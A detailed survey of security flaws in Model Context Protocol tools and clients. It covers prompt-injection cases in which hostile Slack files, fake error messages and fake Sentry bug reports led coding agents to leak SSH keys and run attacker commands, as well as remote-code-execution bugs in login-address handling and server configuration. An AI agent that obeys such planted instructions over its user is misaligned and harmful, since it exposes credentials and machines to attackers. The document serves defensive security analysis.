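In both attacks the hostile text came from a file or document, and the Slack server was used only to send data out. A preview sends data to an outside website even when only colleagues can read the message. This weakness is easy to miss because a company can configure the server so that the agent may post to just one private channel, and might reasonably assume that no data can leave the company that way. Users might then let the agent post without asking them first.

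Embrace The Red reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the server, though it is unclear whether the report was the reason. Archiving ended support, so the server will not receive a patch. It still had more than 14,000 weekly downloads when the advisory came out. Users can fix the problem themselves by adding two lines of code that turn off previews.

The flaw now has a CVE, CVE-2025-34072, although Embrace The Red did not expect Anthropic to publish one. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the researcher who found it gave it 7.5. VulnCheck's score assumes that the attack needs no action from a user, but in both demonstrations someone first had to ask the agent to read the hostile file or document, so the lower score seems fairer.

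### Error messages that ask for a private key

Programs return error messages when a request fails, and an agent normally corrects the request and tries again. In *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025), of the security company CyberArk, shows how an attacker can exploit this behaviour. The paper includes one test with a hostile server and one with an honest server.

The hostile server offered a calculator with a harmless description. When the model called it to add two numbers, the calculator returned a false error message stating that the user's private SSH key was required to continue. The model fetched the key with a separate file-reading tool and repeated the request with the key included. The calculator then returned the correct sum, so the user saw no sign of a problem.

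In the second test, a legitimate tool looked up the weather by sending a date to an outside service controlled by the attacker and passing the reply to the model. The service answered the first request with a fake error requiring the contents of the SSH key after the date. The model added the key, and the service recorded it and returned a temperature.

Anyone who inspected the weather tool would have found nothing wrong with its code or its description. The service could also return normal replies during testing and send the false error only when traffic looked like real use. This makes the weather test more worrying than the calculator, which someone could catch by reading the server's code. A user who trusts a tool also trusts every outside service whose replies it passes on, and most users probably don't know which services those are.

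Kosman also tested whether an attacker could hide instructions in parts of a tool's schema other than the description. These tests did require a hostile server, which offered an adding tool in Cursor:

| Where the hostile text was | Result in Cursor |
|---|---|
| The type of a parameter | Cursor rejected the tool as invalid |
| The list of required parameters | The model tried to comply, but Cursor blocked the call |
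| An extra field that the tool did not use | The attack succeeded |
| The name of a parameter | The attack succeeded |

The last result is the most surprising because the parameter's name only implied that its value should be the contents of a private key. The name contained no command, yet the model filled in the contents. In a Hacker News thread that Bogdanp (2025) started about *Poison everywhere*, Willison called the work an extension of earlier warnings about installing bad tools. That description fits the schema tests and the calculator, but the weather tool was not a bad tool.

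Kosman recommends that companies watch for unexpected calls right after an error and for tools that ask for information. This seems practical, since a weather service has no reason to ask for a private key.

### Fake bug reports that made agents run code

The strongest demonstration of this kind in 2026 used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from apps and websites. A website that uses Sentry includes a key, called a DSN, in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Sentry designed the key to be public, and it gives no access to existing reports, but anyone who copies it can send a report of their own.

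Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, published on 9 June 2026, described an attack on coding agents through Sentry's MCP server. Tenet's researchers sent fake error reports with a section that imitated Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. The advice included a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the fake report through the genuine Sentry server and ran the command on the developer's machine.

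Tenet calls this "agentjacking". The attacker's program runs with all the developer's permissions, so it can reach passwords for cloud services, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that firewalls and other security software did not detect the attack, because the agent was allowed to take every step. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

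The attack, which requires only a public key and a convincing error report, succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests, but accounts differ on which coding agents that figure covers. The Next Web and Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* give it for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex together, while Forkast gives it for Claude Code alone.

Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that accepted such reports. That is an upper limit on the number at risk, because an organisation is in danger only if its developers let an agent read Sentry reports and run commands. In Tenet's tests, more than 100 agents acted on the fake reports, which is a better indication of the danger. Some of those agents were at real companies, including a technology company worth $250 billion. At least some of Tenet's tests apparently reached other people's computers,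 whereas the other researchers attacked their own accounts and machines.

CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes this as "successfully compromising" several of America's largest companies. Tenet writes more cautiously that the attack puts credentials within an attacker's reach, which does not mean anyone stole them.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one piece of text. An attacker could presumably evade the filter by rewording the report. In August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Tenet presented a follow-up in which a company's own agents rerouted its email and web traffic around its firewall.

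### Testing Willison's three conditions

Willison called the GitHub attack an example of the "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Three weeks later, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he argued that an attacker can easily trick any agent that has all three into giving up the data. Developers can tell a model to ignore hostile instructions, but attackers can phrase them in endless ways, so nobody can be sure that the model will resist every time.

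This is useful because it doesn't depend on making models harder to fool. If the argument is right, removing any one of the three conditions should prevent the theft. All five demonstrations with honest servers meet them:

| Demonstration | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Private repositories | A public issue | A public pull request |
| Supabase | The rest of the database | A support ticket | The same ticket |
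| Slack | A settings file, or another channel | A source code file, or a document | A link preview |
| Weather tool | An SSH key | An error message | The next weather request |
| Sentry | Credentials on the developer's machine | A fake error report | The attacker's program |

In the GitHub and Supabase cases, a single server met all three conditions, so a careful user could have spotted the danger by looking at that server alone. The danger is harder to spot in the other cases because it arises only when a user connects separate tools to the same agent. A weather tool and a file-reading tool are each harmless alone, so someone who reviewed them one at a time would approve both.

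The route by which stolen data leaves is also easy to overlook. Any tool that passes text to an outside service can carry it, even a weather lookup. Most agents that use the internet therefore meet the third condition of Willison's test, whether or not their developers intended it. Because many useful agents fail the test, it is less helpful for telling safe agents from dangerous ones.

The Sentry attack shows a different limit of Willison's argument, which works well for theft but doesn't cover other harm. Once an agent has run an attacker's program, the program can read files and contact the internet by itself. It could also delete the developer's work or install something that stays on the machine, without sending any data out. An agent that reads untrusted text and can run commands is therefore dangerous even if there is nothing worth stealing.

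It is less clear that attackers can succeed "easily", because researchers mostly publish the attacks that worked, and only Tenet's demonstration included success rates.

### Who is responsible

The companies involved mostly disagree about where the fault lies. Invariant Labs called its finding a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's server, but wrote in the same post that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. It wanted a fix in the agent system, where its own products work. Tenet blames a limitation of the models, and Supabase blames the way models interact with tools. Supabase also leaves much of the protection to developers, who must choose which data to connect.

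Of these cases, the Slack server's is the closest to an ordinary software flaw. Its developers could have turned off link previews with two lines of code, without making the server less useful. In the Supabase case, the main problem was excessive permissions, because an agent that lists support tickets does not need access to the entire database.

GitHub and Sentry have a harder problem because their servers exist to return text that other people wrote. A server that removed everything resembling an instruction would be of little use, since a bug report often has to include steps for reproducing the bug, and an honest suggestion for a fix may well contain a command. Sentry's filter was weak, but the company seems largely right that it can't solve the problem at the root.

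That leaves defence to the host and the model. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reached a similar conclusion about GhostSplice, an attack that does use a hostile server, and wrote that the defence falls to the client. It reported advice from ASSET, the research group that discovered GhostSplice, that hosts should treat server output as data, not as instructions, and should not let values from one tool's output pass unchecked into a call to another tool.

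The host is well placed to do this because it handles every tool output and proposed call. GitHub's server can't detect that an agent intends to send a file to Slack, but both steps pass through the host. ASSET's rule could have interrupted all five attacks. But moving information between tools is much of what people want agents to do, so a host that checked every transfer would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

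Supabase points to a more thorough design called CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. One model reads untrusted data but can't act on it, while the other decides which tools to call without seeing that data. Supabase suggests it for companies that run the whole system themselves, including the model. Someone who only connects a server to Cursor can't rebuild Cursor this way.

### Whether narrow permissions and approval are enough

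Some programmers thought the GitHub attack revealed little that was new. In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, a commenter called losvedir argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should expect it to do whatever the credential allows. GitHub lets users create access tokens for a single repository. If the user in the demonstration had given the agent a token for only the Pac-Man game's repository, the agent could not have read the private ones.

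This is correct and probably the best advice for GitHub users. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, but says tokens can be too rigid. It proposes a rule that restricts an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the attack without requiring a separate token for each project. The rule would be inconvenient for developers who regularly work across several repositories.

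Narrow permissions help most when the attacker wants something the user's task does not require. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *GitHub MCP Exploited* lists other tools that mix sensitive and public information, such as email, calendars and customer records. An email assistant needs all three of Willison's conditions to do its job, so restricting its permissions enough to remove one would make the assistant much less useful.

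Even a very narrow permission can allow more than it seems to. In the Slack case, an agent that could post to only one private channel could still send data to any website. Supabase's read-only mode would have prevented the agent from writing private data into the ticket. But the agent would still have read the hostile instructions and had access to the data, and it could have used another tool to send the data out. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in that mode. In the Sentry attack, the agent needed only to read error reports and run commands, and a developer who wants an agent to fix bugs will usually allow both.

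The other common reply is that users should check what an agent does before approving it. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers who check carefully can avoid the GitHub attack. A user who had asked about issues in a public game would have good reason to refuse when the agent tried to open private repositories.

But approval fatigue weakens this check too. Invariant Labs believes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Embrace The Red calls the gradual loss of caution a "normalization of deviance". Supabase recommends manual approval but expects users to tire of it. None of the three measured how common approval fatigue is.

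Approval is also less useful when the hostile step resembles the task. Someone who asked for a summary in Slack expects the agent to post a message and may not find a link in it strange. A developer who asked an agent to fix errors expects it to run commands, and Tenet's fake report made its command look like official advice from Sentry.

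## Remote code execution when a client connects or signs in to a server

The GitHub, Slack and Sentry attacks all depended on a model following planted instructions. But an MCP client also accepts data from a server before the model is involved, such as the address of a login page. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found popular programs that handled this data so carelessly that a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine. An approval dialog doesn't prevent this, because the commands run before the model proposes a tool call.

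### How a login address became a command

In early 2025 many hosts, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, could connect only to local servers. People who wanted to use a remote server used mcp-remote, an open-source program that runs on the user's machine and relays messages between the host and the server. Cloudflare and Hugging Face featured it in their guides.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), published on 9 July, describes a flaw in this program, CVE-2025-6514. To add a remote server, the user puts its web address in the host's settings. If the server is malicious, the attack then goes like this:

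1. The host starts mcp-remote, which contacts the server. The server refuses the request and demands a sign-in.
2. mcp-remote requests the details of the sign-in service. The reply includes the address of a login page, which the attacker has written.
3. mcp-remote registers with the server, as new clients normally do, and adds some standard sign-in details to the end of the address.
4. mcp-remote passes the address to a software package called open, which is supposed to show the page in the user's browser.
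5. On Windows, open puts the address into a command for PowerShell, a command shell (a program that reads text and runs it as commands). PowerShell treats part of the address as a further command and runs it with the user's permissions.

The user doesn't have to log in or click anything. To demonstrate the attack, JFrog's researchers used it to open the Windows calculator, a common and harmless way to prove remote code execution.

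Even if the server isn't malicious, an attacker on the same local network can intercept an unencrypted connection to it and supply the false address. JFrog considers this likely inside companies, where people tend to trust servers on their own network and connect to them insecurely.

### Why checking the address did not stop it

The sign-in code came from MCP's official TypeScript development kit. It rejected login addresses that weren't in a valid format, and it normally replaced characters that addresses can't contain, such as spaces. But a valid address can still include characters that have a special meaning in PowerShell.

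JFrog's researchers needed several attempts to get full control. They first supplied the location of a program on the user's disk. Windows ran it, but they could not pass it any instructions. A program stored on another computer also ran, but only after Windows displayed a security warning. They then hid a command in what looked like an ordinary web address. PowerShell ran it, but the check had replaced the spaces, so only very simple commands worked. Finally they found an unusual type of address in which the check did not replace the spaces, which let them run any command.

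On macOS and Linux, the open package passes the address directly to the system's program for opening files and links. No shell reads the address, so a command hidden in it does not run. An attacker could still run an existing program on the computer, with limited control over what it did. JFrog thought full command execution might be possible on these systems with further research, but did not demonstrate it.

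Unlike prompt injection, this flaw can be fixed completely. If a developer starts the browser directly and passes the address as a separate value, no part of the address can run as a command.

CVE-2025-6514 has a severity score of 9.6 and affects mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. According to SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients*, mcp-remote's maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed the flaw the month before JFrog announced it. The fixed version, 0.1.16, cleans the address before opening it.

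### Whether anyone attacked mcp-remote users

JFrog wrote that this was the first time anyone had achieved full remote code execution "in a real-world scenario" on a user's machine through an untrusted remote server. Its report describes only the researchers' own tests. JFrog apparently used "real-world" to mean that the flaw was in software people actually used, set up in the normal way.

The official CVE record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, made that assessment about 24 minutes after the record was published, so it shows only that CISA knew of no attacks at the time. The copy of the record kept by GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, still had the same assessment and timestamp in November 2026, so CISA has probably never revisited it.

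GCVE's entry also includes a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely someone is to try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 5 November 2026 the estimate for CVE-2025-6514 was 77%, higher than for more than 99% of flaws. This is a good reason to update, but the score is a statistical forecast, and it covers all attempts, including ones that fail.

Docker went much further in its series of "horror stories", with a headline claiming that a supply chain attack had "Compromised 437,000 Environments". That number is a count of mcp-remote downloads, and a vulnerable copy can be exploited only if it connects to a hostile server or an attacker intercepts its traffic. Docker names no victim. "Supply chain attack" is also the wrong term, since it normally means that someone tampered with software before others installed it, and nobody had tampered with mcp-remote.

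Docker used the story to promote its own way of running MCP servers in containers, a form of sandboxing, but conceded further down that containers would not have prevented this flaw, because mcp-remote runs outside them. Its more relevant advice was to stop using mcp-remote and let Docker's software handle the sign-in.

A week after Docker's article, JFrog's account on X repeated the claim that the flaw had compromised more than 437,000 environments, though JFrog's report doesn't say this. Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a page that tracks mentions of the flaw, includes the post. Later that month someone offered to sell a working exploit. In August 2026 the security company Aviatrix posted that attackers were using the flaw "in MCP servers", but the post gave no evidence, and the flaw is in a program on the user's side. None of these posts documents a real attack, though attacks are quite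 possible, especially with exploit code for sale.

### How a web page could reach MCP Inspector

An attacker could run code through MCP Inspector, Anthropic's official tool for testing MCP servers, without operating a server. Inspector consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy, a background program that connects the page to the server being tested. If that server is local, the page sends the proxy the command to start it, and the proxy runs the command.

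In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, Lumelsky (2025) explains that the proxy did not check who had sent the command. Lumelsky's employer, Oligo Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, had a severity score of 9.4.

The proxy was meant to accept connections only from the developer's own machine, but the developer's browser is also on that machine and runs code from every website the developer visits. In Oligo's demonstration, the developer followed Anthropic's quickstart guide, which started Inspector automatically, and then visited a malicious page. Code on that page sent a request to the proxy, which ran the attacker's command. This worked even if the browser stopped the page from reading the proxy's reply.

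Browsers are supposed to restrict how public websites send requests to programs on the user's machine. Oligo got around this through a 19-year-old flaw in major browsers, which had failed to block 0.0.0.0, an address that leads to the user's own machine. Oligo also showed that the attack worked with DNS rebinding, in which the attacker makes their own website's name point to the visitor's machine. The browser then treats the page and the proxy as part of the same site.

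Oligo also found copies of Inspector that anyone on the internet could reach. An attacker could send commands to these copies without waiting for a developer to visit a web page.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. The proxy now requires a session token, a secret string that Inspector creates when it starts, and checks which website a request comes from. Another researcher had reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, before Oligo reported it on 18 April. GitLab credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable in its advisory. The CVE record came out on 13 June, eleven weeks after the first report. As with mcp-remote, CISA listed exploitation as "none" within half an hour of the record's publication, according to GCVE. Such an early listing is little evidence of whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

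Developers of other tools later made similar mistakes. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026) recorded a flaw in MCP's official Python development kit. One of the kit's methods for connecting to a server did not check which website a request came from, a check Anthropic had added to Inspector a year earlier. The flaw was less serious, with a score of 7.6, and affected only a connection method that the kit's maintainers were already retiring.

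Two months later, *Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode (GHSA-632h-h47v-g4x4)* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) described an attack on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode can run as a local service that accepts requests, including requests to update itself. Under certain conditions, a malicious web page could send an update request with the location of the attacker's package in place of a version number. OpenCode then installed the package, which ran the attacker's code. The flaw was not in OpenCode's use of MCP, but its developers made much the same mistake as Inspector's. Both treated a request from the local machine as if it must have come from the user.

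### The same login flaw in Claude Code and Gemini CLI

On 23 June 2025, ten days after the CVE record appeared, the security company Veria Labs reported a way around the session token Anthropic used to protect Inspector. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) describes a problem its researchers had found before that in use-mcp, a Cloudflare software library for web pages that connect to MCP servers. Like mcp-remote, the library opened whatever login address the server supplied. Some addresses contain a script instead of a location, and a browser that opens one runs the script as part of the current page. A malicious server could use this to take over the user's account on that website.

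Inspector had the same weakness, with worse consequences. The attacker's script ran inside Inspector's own page, where it could read the session token and use it to send the proxy a command, which the proxy would run. The developer had to connect Inspector to a hostile server first. That is a smaller risk than visiting a web page, but Inspector is meant for testing unfamiliar servers. This second flaw is CVE-2025-58444.

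Claude Code already had the obvious protection of accepting only login addresses that began with http or https. But it then passed the address to the Windows command prompt, so when Veria Labs added a command to the end of an ordinary web address, Windows ran it. The next version of Claude Code used PowerShell instead, and the researchers successfully adapted their attack to it.

The PowerShell attack also worked unchanged on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which used the same open package as mcp-remote. Veria Labs put a full command in an ordinary web address, whereas JFrog had needed an unusual type of address to run one. Allowing only ordinary web addresses, which a developer might have thought sufficient after reading JFrog's report, would therefore not have stopped the attack.

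Like use-mcp, ChatGPT opened the login address without checking it. But OpenAI had set a content security policy, which limits the scripts a page may run, so the browser blocked the attacker's script. OpenAI's developers didn't need to foresee this attack for the policy to stop it, which is a good argument for having more than one layer of protection.

Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports similar flaws in several other clients, including the code editors VS Code and Windsurf. Some of these clients opened the address without a shell, using a standard system function that accepts files as well as web pages. A malicious server could therefore make the computer run a program already on it or, in some cases, one stored elsewhere. The system often displays a warning first, but some file types run without one.

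Obsidian Security traces the problem to how MCP clients find a login page. A developer who adds a "Log in with Google" button to a website already knows Google's address and writes it into the code. An MCP client has to work with servers its developer has never heard of, so it gets the login address from the server. Developers who had used OAuth for years may never have had to treat a login address as hostile. Obsidian Security therefore wants the MCP specification to include clearer guidance on opening these addresses, which seems reasonable given how many separate teams made the same mistake.

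The open package's documentation includes a warning that the package offers no security guarantees and that developers must clean untrusted input themselves. Tens of thousands of other packages depend on open, and Obsidian Security suspects that few people notice the warning.

### OpenCode and the limits of a quiet fix

On 19 October 2026, fifteen months after JFrog's report, Pillar Security disclosed almost the same flaw in OpenCode. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), OpenCode also used the `open` package, which passed the server's login address to PowerShell. Someone reported this danger to the package's developers in 2023, and they fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode still used an older version.

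The flaw affected OpenCode versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows. OpenCode has more than 218,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of its popularity. Pillar Security proposed a severity score of 9.8, slightly more than mcp-remote's 9.6. This seems too high, because mcp-remote could begin a sign-in as soon as the host started, whereas an OpenCode user had to start one deliberately. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that the attack needed no additional action from the user, which is true only once the sign-in has begun.

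Anomaly, which develops OpenCode, fixed the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33. It did not request a CVE number or publish a warning, and it described the change as a routine reorganisation of the code that opens the browser. Security scanners rely on published records to find known flaws, so they can't alert anyone who still has a vulnerable version. Those users have to check the version number themselves, and have little reason to unless they have read about the flaw in the news.

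According to Pillar Security, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of dangers it tries to protect users from. OpenCode's security policy similarly places any server that a user has configured "outside our trust boundary". This makes sense for a local server, which already runs with the user's permissions, but much less sense for a remote one. Someone who adds a web address expects to exchange data with the server without giving its owner control of their computer, as when visiting a website.

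A remote server can also become malicious after the user has added it. The Hacker News points out that an attacker could take over a legitimate server or acquire its domain name. Anomaly fixed the flaw, but its decision not to publish a warning about it is hard to justify, since it has published warnings about other flaws in OpenCode this year.

Developers have now fixed this kind of flaw in several different ways:

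| Program | Fix |
|---|---|
| mcp-remote | Cleans the address before opening it |
| use-mcp | Rejects addresses that contain a script |
| Gemini CLI | No longer uses the open package; Google's own code neutralises quotation marks before PowerShell reads the address |
| Claude Code | Opens the browser without a command shell |
| OpenCode | Accepts only http and https addresses, and uses a newer version of open that quotes them correctly |

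Claude Code's fix is the most reliable because it doesn't use a shell, so nothing can interpret the address as a command. Veria Labs considers Google's fix effective but not very robust. Pillar Security found that the newer version of `open` fixed OpenCode's vulnerability, and that the new address check would not have stopped the attack. It recommends that developers never pass untrusted addresses to a shell.

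Anthropic also changed the TypeScript development kit to reject the script addresses that Veria Labs had used against Inspector. This protected every client built on the kit once its developers updated, without needing a separate fix for each program. But the change could not prevent the OpenCode attack, which used an ordinary web address. Many developers seem to have learned to check what kind of address a server sends, but they still pass it to a shell.

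### Credentials sent to an attacker's sign-in service

A malicious server can also exploit the sign-in process without running any code. In September 2026 the maintainers of MCP's official Python development kit announced a flaw that let a server steal the credentials an application uses to access a different, genuine service. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that the security company Cycode discovered the flaw.

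After a login, the client exchanges a short-lived code for a token. It sends the code with its client secret, which is the application's password, and a one-time proof that it is the same program that began the sign-in. This proof is part of a protection called PKCE, and it normally prevents anyone else from using a stolen code.

The Python kit did not always check where it was sending these three items. A malicious server could name the attacker's sign-in service, or name the genuine service but give the attacker's address for the final exchange. The client then sent the attacker the code, the secret and the proof together, so PKCE offered no protection. In a test, Cycode used the stolen items to obtain a valid token from the genuine service, with all the application's permissions.

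The user had little chance of noticing, because the login page was the real one. Some applications sign in automatically, and attacking them required no user action. The maintainers gave the flaw a severity score of 7.5 for automatic sign-ins and 6.5 for those that involve a person. It had no CVE number as of 29 September.

The July 2026 revision of MCP had added a check on which service issued a sign-in response. That check would probably not have stopped the version of the attack that used the genuine login page, because the response did come from the genuine service. The failure came afterwards, when the client sent the credentials to an address that the malicious server had supplied.

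The flaw affects applications that use the kit's sign-in features to connect to a remote server, in versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. The maintainers released fixes on 7 September in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. The client now works out which sign-in service it expects before it fetches any details, and rejects details that name a different one.

For automatic sign-ins, however, the maintainers warn that "upgrading changes nothing" until the developer also specifies which service the credentials belong to. Otherwise the client still goes wherever the MCP server directs it. Developers also need to clear old client registrations, which are not tied to a particular service. If an application may have connected to a malicious server, developers should replace its client secret too, because a stolen secret works until someone changes it.

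Version 1.30.0 produces a warning when a developer has not named the service, but Python hides that type of warning by default. A developer could therefore install the update, see no warning and reasonably assume that the application was safe.

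## Remote code execution through server configuration

The sign-in flaws in mcp-remote and OpenCode let an attacker hide a command in a web address. With local MCP servers, an attacker does not need such a flaw, because anyone who can change the host's settings can choose the command that starts the server. In 2025 and 2026, researchers set this command through a Slack message, a file in a shared project and forms on public websites.

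### Why a configuration entry is a command

A host usually keeps its list of MCP servers in a text file. The entry for a local server contains a name, a command (such as the program that runs Python code) and the command's arguments (such as the location of the server's code).

The command doesn't have to start an MCP server. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a technical report from the software security company OX Security, explains that the operating system still runs a command that does something else. The client then fails to connect and the host receives an error, but by that time the command may have deleted files or given an attacker access to the machine.

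This is a problem only when someone who doesn't control the computer can write the entry. A person who controls it could run the same command without MCP.

### A Slack message that changed Cursor's settings

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes how a stranger could write an entry in Cursor's server configuration. Abu's research group, Aim Labs at the company Aim Security, named the attack CurXecute. The flaw is CVE-2025-54135.

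In the demonstration, the user had connected Cursor to a Slack server. The attacker posted a message in a public Slack channel with instructions to "improve" Cursor's MCP configuration file. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent read the attacker's message and suggested an edit that added a new server entry. The entry's command created an empty file on the user's computer, but the attacker could have used any command.

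Cursor saved the suggested edit to disk before the user accepted or rejected it, and started any new server as soon as its entry appeared in the file. The command therefore ran even if the user rejected the edit.

SecurityWeek describes the fault slightly differently, as a failure to ask for approval before creating a sensitive MCP file. According to Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, an attacker would need to combine this fault with a separate prompt injection vulnerability. The distinction is useful because Cursor can't guarantee that hostile messages won't manipulate its model, but it can prevent a manipulated model from editing the file that specifies which programs run.

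Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers had a fix ready the next day. Abu gives Cursor 1.3 as the first safe version, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* gives 1.3.9, so 1.3.9 is the safer choice.

### An approval that covered only a name

On 5 August 2025, four days after Aim Labs' report, the security company Check Point published another way to run code through Cursor's settings. The attack, which Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) call MCPoison in *CVE-2025-54136*, doesn't involve a model.

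Cursor also reads MCP entries from a file inside each project, and programmers often share projects through a repository. When someone opened a project with a new entry, Cursor prompted them to approve the entry. But Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name and did not check whether the entry's command had changed since.

An attacker who could edit the project could therefore add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the name. Cursor ran the new command without asking when the colleague next updated the project, and every time they opened it. Check Point's researchers used this to open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The attack resembles a rug pull, except that the attacker changes a command instead of a tool description, so success doesn't depend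 on a model following malicious instructions.

An attacker must be able to change a shared project in which the victim has already approved a server, or to write files on the victim's machine, according to *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Most strangers lack this access. A malicious colleague could also hide code elsewhere in the project, but the victim would have to run it, whereas Cursor ran the altered server entry as soon as the project opened.

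Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Check Point tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an extra space, now requires a new approval. Trail of Bits and Rashidi recommend a similar rule for tool descriptions. The rule works better for commands because a short command is easier to check than a long description, although a user can still approve a command without understanding it.

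According to Tenable, attackers did not exploit either flaw before the researchers disclosed it. A related mistake, CVE-2025-64109, appeared in a test version of Cursor's command-line tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) describes how the tool immediately ran an entry from a downloaded project without asking the user. An attacker only had to publish a project on GitHub and get someone to open it. Cursor fixed this in a version dated 17 September 2025.

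### Web applications that let visitors add servers

Some AI applications run on a company's server and let people build agents and connect them to tools through a browser. If such an application lets users add local MCP servers, the command that starts each one runs on the company's machine, not the user's. Someone who should only be able to build a chatbot can then run programs with the application's permissions and may reach access keys and other people's data.

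OX Security found this problem in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI workflows that IBM owns. Langflow's developers designed it mainly for use on a person's own computer, but OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Langflow gave any visitor a session token without requiring a password. With that token, the visitor could add an MCP server and enter any command.

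The developers of Flowise, a similar tool, had anticipated the danger, so Flowise accepted only a few approved programs and removed special characters from the entry. But one approved program, which normally launches JavaScript packages, has an option for running other commands. OX put its command in that option, and Flowise ran it. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists this flaw as CVE-2026-40933 and describes the same weakness in Upsonic, a framework for building agents.

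Flowise had an earlier flaw in the same feature, CVE-2025-59528. Flowise evaluated the text of the entry as JavaScript while reading it, so an attacker did not need to get a program past the filter.

Letta and DocsGPT, two other platforms for building AI assistants, offered only remote MCP servers in their web forms, but their software still accepted local ones. OX's researchers captured the request that a form sent, changed the connection type to STDIO and added a command. On Letta, the command ran on the company's production servers. Both companies have fixed their own websites.

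### How far MCP is involved in Langflow's later flaws

IBM has since repaired Langflow's checks on MCP entries several times. In a bulletin of 2 July 2026, IBM reported that Langflow did not fully check MCP configuration files before starting the programs they named. An attacker with an ordinary account could use this flaw to run code. IBM fixed it in version 1.10.1.

That version had another flaw, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026), a copy of the official record. An MCP entry can include environment variables as well as a command. Langflow's developers blocked variables they considered dangerous, but their blocklist omitted three that can make a command shell run code. Attackers could exploit this without an account. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists more flaws that IBM fixed in version 1.11.0, including one that let attackers bypass a rule that only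 the local machine could add MCP servers.

On 28 October 2026 IBM disclosed four more Langflow flaws, which have less to do with MCP configuration. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that two of them have severity scores of 9.8 and can be exploited without an account. IBM describes one of the four as remote code execution "through model context protocol tool enumeration". Tool enumeration means asking an MCP server for its list of tools.

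In this case Langflow is the server. It can offer its workflows as tools to other AI applications, and anyone who can reach that service may be able to request the list of tools. Metasploit, a widely used collection of software for testing attacks, includes a module that requests this list without credentials but doesn't run any code. It is unclear how an attacker gets from the list to running commands. The attacker seems to get in through MCP, but nothing suggests that they add a configuration entry.

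IBM describes another of the four flaws as an incomplete fix to Langflow's automatic login. Of the two flaws that require an account, one lets an attacker make Langflow's built-in assistant write harmful code, and the other exposes credentials. Neither description mentions MCP, so calling all four "MCP flaws" would be misleading.

The only fix is version 1.13.0, which also turns automatic login off by default. That change may protect more people than any single repair, because the attack OX demonstrated also relied on automatic login. In *Langflow*, Cornelißen (2026) found no reports of attacks using the October flaws as of 3 November. But CISA lists six other Langflow flaws as known to have been exploited, so attackers already know the software well.

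### What OX Security tested

OX Security published its findings on 15 April 2026. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* presents them as one flaw in MCP's official development kits, which many separate products had inherited. The kits' standard method for starting a local server passes any command it receives to the operating system. OX names the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust kits. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report, extends the claim to all ten official kits.

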